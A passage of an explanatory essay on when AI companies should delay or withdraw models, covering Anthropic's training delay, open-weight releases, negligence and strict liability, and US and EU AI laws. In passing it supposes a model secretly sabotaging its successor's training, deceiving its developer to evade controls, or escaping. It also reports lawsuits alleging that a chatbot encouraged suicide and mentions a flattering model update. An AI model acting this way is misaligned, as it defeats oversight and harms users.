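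Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of delay on 30 November. His essay reported three separate decisions, though headlines described a pause on the company's next release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes two of these decisions. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, because these "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited the use of one model inside the company while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. The third decision was to delay *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for a future model by at least six weeks, or longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

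No incident prompted this last delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

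The pause on releases is the easiest decision to justify. The company knew what its new models could do and had learned that its classifiers weren't good enough for them. On the ex ante view, waiting is better for each person if the extra safety is worth more to them than a few weeks of a better model, which it probably is for most people. On the ex post view, we also have to consider the people harmed by the delay. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If faster AI development would bring cures sooner, a long enough delay will cause somebody's death, and that person's complaint is as strong as an attack victim's. The effect of a six-week pause is probably small, because developing medicines with a new model takes time, but a defender of much longer pauses can't ignore it.

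The conditional-risk standard supports all three decisions because it doesn't require anyone to wait for an incident, and weak evidence of safety can be reason enough to stop. The hindsight view can't be applied until the outcomes are known. If the next model turns out harmless, some people will call the delay a waste, but a careful company should expect most of its precautions to look unnecessary afterward. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests investors did not think the delay would cost much, or that they valued the caution, but it isn't evidence about the model's safety.

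Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei has proposed that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. A waiting period reduces risk only if warning signs appear during it, so a 14-day wait would reveal nothing about the imaginary model whose alarm sounds after three months.

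The harshest critics think all this is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top," in which other companies copy its safety practices, but to do this it stays at the front of the race to build more powerful AI. If even its best practices are "woefully inadequate," as Mowshowitz believes, getting other companies to copy them doesn't justify encouraging the race to build more powerful AI.

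Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers' choices can make the danger from AI larger or smaller. That is true, and it is a good reason not to treat a release-day estimate as final, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's choices are enough. Amodei adds that if the company ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop." This has the form of an if-then commitment, but it includes no test, no threshold and nobody outside the company to decide whether the condition has been met.

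Defenders can cite the November delays as evidence that a company with close competitors accepted a real disadvantage alone, even though its own argument about collective action had made doing so look futile, while critics can note that nothing in version 3.4 plainly required it to postpone training, so the decision depended on the people in charge. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei is open to a law that would block models above certain thresholds unless safety improves correspondingly. Such a law would restore something like the original promise and also apply it to Anthropic's rivals.

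### Releases that nobody can undo

OpenAI could take back its flattering update because the model ran on its own computers. On Monday, it began answering users' messages with a different version. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up this power, because anyone can download them and run the model privately. They can also train it further, which often removes its safeguards. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a license that lets anyone copy and modify them. DeepSeek can publish a safer successor, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

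If the company with the alarm hosts its model and withdraws it when the alarm sounds, the total risk is 0.04 percent. If it publishes the weights, the alarm can't reduce the risk, which stays at 0.2 percent. Both figures are within the company's limit of 0.5 percent. But if it publishes the weights, there is a 6.5 percent chance that it will learn the risk is about 2.5 percent and be unable to do anything about it.

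A company that can't respond to later evidence needs better evidence before release. In the example, where a flawed model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the company could publish the weights only if it estimated the chance of a flaw at 5 percent or less. If it hosted the model and could be relied on to stop after an alarm, the total risk would stay within the limit at a chance of up to 25 percent. The conditional-risk standard would allow only 20 percent, because above that the remaining risk would exceed the limit even without an alarm. The company could also host the model for three months and publish the weights only if there was no alarm. With the original 2 percent chance of a flaw, the total risk would again be 0.04 percent, because in this example no catastrophe can happen in the first three months. In practice, hosting the model first would reduce the risk by less,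 since other people's changes to a published model could create dangers that the alarm never tested for.

OpenAI faced this problem in July 2025, when it postponed the release of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in several years, to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." To find out what an attacker might do with the model, OpenAI's researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They judged that even this version did not reach the "High" level. They also found that it added little to the biological abilities of open models already available, which is an argument from marginal risk. OpenAI published the weights in August.

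Testing the worst version of a model before release makes sense when nobody can correct a mistake afterward. The argument from marginal risk is weaker for a permanent release than for a temporary one. If rivals later withdrew or improved their hosted models, a company could do the same with its own hosted model, but published weights would remain available and might become the best tool an attacker could find.

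Publishing weights has benefits that this calculation leaves out. Independent researchers can study the model closely, and its users don't depend on a company that might change it, raise its price or shut it down. If the company had suddenly withdrawn the model, the hospitals that had dismissed their staff would have been safer with their own copy. For a model with little power to cause a catastrophe, those benefits could easily outweigh the loss of control.

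A hosted release can also become permanent if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without its classifiers and the developer can't withdraw it. Any plan to stop after an alarm therefore has to include security. This also makes the purpose of Anthropic's delay clearer. If the company trains a model before it can protect the weights, a theft may leave it unable to reverse its decision.

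Even a model that never leaves the company's computers can do harm that withdrawing it won't undo. In its policy, Anthropic recommends testing whether models could carry out irreversible sabotage, which it says would generally mean undetected sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from models used inside the company. Suppose a model secretly alters its successor's training, and the company discovers this a year later. By then the company may have used the successor to help train a third model, and switching off the first model wouldn't repair the other two.

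## What the law asks before harm and after it

The company behind the medicines assistant may have been right to release it, even if it later puts a patient in hospital. Courts and legislatures mostly treat the decision and the injury separately. They judge whether the release was allowed, and whether the company took enough care, by what people could foresee beforehand, but the injury alone can create a duty to compensate. This separation makes sense only if people harmed by a justified risk are owed something.

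### Insurance or a debt

Endörfer objects that the ex ante view would allow airlines to give Jeb, the farmer who loses an arm to falling debris, fifty cents in advance and nothing after the accident. Defenders can reply that people dislike risk. Suppose losing an arm is like losing half of a livelihood worth $1 million, and every halving of a person's wealth is equally bad. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss is then as bad as losing 69 cents for certain. A resident would refuse fifty cents in place of full insurance but would accept a dollar. This reply, like the one about dread, therefore fails if the airlines pay slightly more.

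The reply is stronger if the budget is fixed. Suppose the airlines will spend $10 million on the ten million residents. They could give everyone a dollar, or give everyone fifty cents and keep $5 million for the ten people they expect to injure. On the same assumptions, the second plan is about 19 percent better for every resident, so the ex ante Pareto principle favors it. Endörfer answers that a more generous advance payment would cost each of millions of passengers very little. If the airlines made that payment, the ex ante view would allow them to leave Jeb with nothing after the accident. The view can justify compensation as good insurance, but not as something Jeb is owed because he lost an arm.

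The ex post view gives Jeb that claim, but it does not permit every risk whose victims would be compensated. In Endörfer's example, someone loads five of a revolver's six chambers, aims at a stranger's legs and pulls the trigger once. This is wrong even if the shooter pays in full for any injury. Money also cannot make up for a death. If debris would kill people, Endörfer would permit flying only if a ban would cause more harm of similar seriousness, and he accepts that perhaps we should not route flights over homes. An AI company with a large compensation fund would still have to show that it was right to take the risk.

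### What reasonable care costs

In most American injury cases the victim has to prove *negligence*, a lack of reasonable care. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand put the test into algebra while deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbor. A precaution is required if

B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

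Suppose a program that checks the assistant's answers for dangerous drug combinations costs $200,000. Without it, there is a 5 percent chance of injuries costing $10 million, an expected loss of $500,000. The company is careless if it leaves the program out. If the program cost $800,000, the company could leave it out without being careless, and the injured patients would get no compensation.

The probability in the formula can change after release. Suppose pausing the assistant for a week costs $150,000. On release day, the weekly chance of a $1 million injury seemed to be 1 percent, so a pause would have prevented only $10,000 in expected losses. After the pharmacist's letter, the chance is 20 percent and the expected loss is $200,000, so the company has to pause. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania decision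 that applies the same idea to medicines. A drug company breaches its duty if it introduces or keeps selling a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Negligence law therefore already contains something like the conditional-risk standard, although it weighs the remaining risk against the cost of reducing it instead of setting a fixed limit.

A careful defendant usually owes nothing, however badly things turn out. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a woman was hit by a cricket ball on the road outside a cricket ground. Balls had escaped the ground about six times in thirty years. Britain's highest court held that the club had not been negligent, so it owed her no damages.

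Under *strict liability*, the club would have had to pay. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which may throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful everybody is. Jurors don't have to decide what the blasting company should have foreseen, so their hindsight bias matters less. They also don't have to condemn the blasting. Strict liability uses the outcome to decide who pays but not to judge the decision, which is close to what most people want for Jeb.

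It also affects how much of a risky activity people choose to do. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a truck driver takes a long, scenic route to the grocery store and endangers more pedestrians than he needs to. Few courts would call that negligent. If he had to pay for every accident, he would take the long route only if the view was worth the extra danger.

### When the company can't pay

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), names four conditions that help decide between making companies pay for harm afterward, through liability, and giving them rules beforehand. Liability has the advantage if companies know more about the risks than officials do, and it tends to be cheaper to run because courts act only when somebody sues. Rules have the advantage if companies could not pay for all the harm, or if victims might never sue, for instance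 because they can't tell who hurt them.

Figures from Ramakrishnan show how much a developer's ability to pay can matter. A developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and can choose among three sets of safety measures. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Most the developer can expect to pay |
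|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2 percent | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $200 million | $5 million |

Hand's formula calls for the comprehensive measures, because they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm. But under strict liability, the developer's total cost is $60 million with the basic measures, $75 million with the advanced ones and $205 million with the comprehensive ones. A developer that cares only about money will choose the basic measures.

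Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives such a developer better incentives, because extra care may save it from having to pay. That is true if courts accept the advanced measures as reasonable, because the developer then spends $50 million and owes nothing, instead of expecting to lose $60 million. But if courts demand the comprehensive measures, which cost $200 million, the developer goes back to the basic ones and accepts the expected loss of $60 million. In this example, negligence works better than strict liability only if courts require less care than the formula. No liability rule limited to the developer's assets can make the comprehensive measures worth buying, because a developer that does nothing expects to lose only $100 million. A regulator could require those measures before release.

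Shavell's condition about knowledge seems to favor liability, since AI developers know far more about their models than officials do. But what developers know depends partly on how thoroughly they investigate, and Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages investigation. A thorough test record may help prove that a company was careful, but it may also prove that the company knew about the danger, which exposes it to extra damages. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape paying. For AI, the rules also have to make companies produce information about their models' dangers.

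### Duties on release day and afterward

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly an attempt to do that. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get some power to check it. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

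| | By release | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework | Report incidents; have an independent audit every year from 2028 |
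| EU code of practice | Judge the model's systemic risks acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office | Keep monitoring, update the report, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports the 72-hour deadline and a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required of large frontier developers.

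None of the three state laws sets a level of risk at which a company must withhold or withdraw a model. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so it could enforce a promise to stop after an alarm, but only against a company that had made one. The European code goes further, because its signatories undertake to go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and to act if the risks stop being acceptable, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model. They must also update their report when they have reason to think its justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models. This is a conditional-risk standard, although the company largely decides what "acceptable" means.

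Whether a California developer must report an incident depends heavily on luck. The parts of SB 53's definition that cover loss of control of a model and theft of its weights apply only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A theft that has hurt nobody yet may be the best warning the state could get, and the European code requires signatories to report it within five days. SB 53 does cover one kind of event without victims. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

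### Defects that nobody could have discovered

European victims will soon be able to claim compensation without proving carelessness. Directive 2024/2853 covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone who is injured, including by medically recognized psychological harm, has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

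Under the directive, the manufacturer has a defense if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company itself knew. Suppose the check for drug combinations costs $800,000 and the company reasonably leaves it out. It owes the injured patients nothing under Hand's formula, but its defense under the directive would probably fail, because anybody could have found the fault by typing in the names of the two drugs.

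The defense depends on what was discoverable when the product was marketed and while the manufacturer still controlled it, which includes being able to supply updates. If a hosted assistant has a fault that was undiscoverable at release, the company loses the defense if the fault later becomes discoverable and it leaves the assistant unchanged. A company that has published a model's weights and no longer updates them can keep the defense, even though its users are in more danger because nobody can recall the copies. Member states may remove the defense for some kinds of product, and it would be sensible to start with models that their makers can't recall.

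### Chatbots in court

American courts are considering similar questions in lawsuits over suicides and a killing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the makers of Character.AI after her teenage son's death, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims including negligence and product liability to go ahead. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the companies had been careless.

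The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Seven more suits followed on a single day that November. In December the estate of a woman killed by her son alleged that the chatbot had endorsed his delusion that she was plotting against him. OpenAI has contested the claims against it. According to the Raine complaint, the company compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on mental health, and had kept testing and updating it after release. Both sides are arguing about what the company knew and did at each stage, as they should in a negligence case.

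Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. But no state court had clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, so it is unclear how often victims can rely on product liability.

Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from that alone, though the company could still try to show that it had been careful. This seems fair to families who have no access to a developer's records. But jurors would be reasoning backward from a terrible outcome, so judges would have to limit "malfunction" to behavior that a careful developer would normally prevent.

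### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, wants a stricter rule for the worst cases. Its model bill, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that only use the models would be exempt from this liability, and developers could not shift the cost to them by contract. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after publication.

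The deaths can come from one event or accumulate over twelve months, so the bill treats a correlated disaster and a hundred scattered deaths alike. Catastrophe aversion and the discounted ex post view would both treat them differently.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that frontier AI, like blasting, stays dangerous even with safeguards, and that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The law professor Gabriel Weil adds in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that victims must name a reasonable precaution the company failed to take, and that under current law, not building or releasing the system doesn't count as one. Ramakrishnan disagrees and points to *Lance v. Wyeth*, where selling the drug at all could count as negligence. He has the better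 precedent, though juries may find it hard to say that a company should never have released a model at all.

His main objection to strict liability is that it makes companies pay for all the harm they cause while they collect only part of the good they do. Suppose the medicines assistant causes ten injuries and prevents twenty, with each injury valued at $500,000, and the company earns $3 million from it before claims. Under strict liability the company owes $5 million, so it withdraws the assistant, and there are ten more injuries than before. A company that kept its assistant on the market might make it refuse ordinary questions about doses. Ramakrishnan reports that Weil's answer is to subsidize beneficial AI, but a general subsidy would give the company no reason to answer those questions.

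Most of this doesn't apply to the institute's bill, because ten injuries are far below its thresholds. But the objection does apply to products with enormous numbers of users. If an assistant contributed to 150 deaths in a year and prevented 1,000, compensation would be owed for all 150. The objection also applies to a published model that helps some attackers break into computer systems but helps many more defenders secure them.

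### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Strict liability alone doesn't solve the problem of companies that can't pay, and Weil proposes *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensating the victim, to deal with it. American courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. He would also allow them after an accident small enough to compensate but related to a catastrophe too large to insure. The aim, he writes in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. His formula is

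punitive damages = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes. Cₚ / Cₜ is the victim's share of all ordinary compensation the company should expect to pay. Eₚ measures how much precautions against this accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and Eₐ is the average of that measure over all compensable accidents.

Suppose a release carries a 0.01 percent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $1 billion, and the company's expected ordinary claims are $50 million. An accident that costs $5 million accounts for a tenth of those claims, so it brings punitive damages of a tenth of N, or $100 million. If precautions against that accident would be only half as effective as average at preventing the catastrophe, the punitive damages fall to $50 million. The court awards them after an accident, but the amount depends on the risk the company took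 beforehand.

LawAI, a legal research institute, calls these accidents "near misses," but unlike the near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, they must have harmed somebody. If a model escapes and is caught before it does any harm, nobody has a reason to sue. Courts would also have to quantify a catastrophe that never happened. In another article for LawAI, Weil accepts that this is formidably difficult but notes that the problem isn't unique to liability. A regulator that sets a risk threshold needs the same estimate.

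Weil concedes that the scheme works poorly if companies expect few small accidents before a large one. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. The amount owed can again exceed what anyone could pay. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 trillion.

An Oxford Law Blogs (2025) article proposes making frontier companies jointly liable for any damages the responsible company can't pay, which would give them a reason to monitor each other. This would help with medium-sized disasters, but five developers with $5 billion each could cover only $25 billion of a $200 billion loss.

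Weil also suggests that legislatures require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer to cover a model before training or releasing it, so liability would partly constrain the decision before any harm occurred. But an insurer, like a developer, can't lose more than its own capital. It therefore has the same reason to ignore most of the loss from a catastrophe far larger than that, unless the government also sets a limit on the risk.
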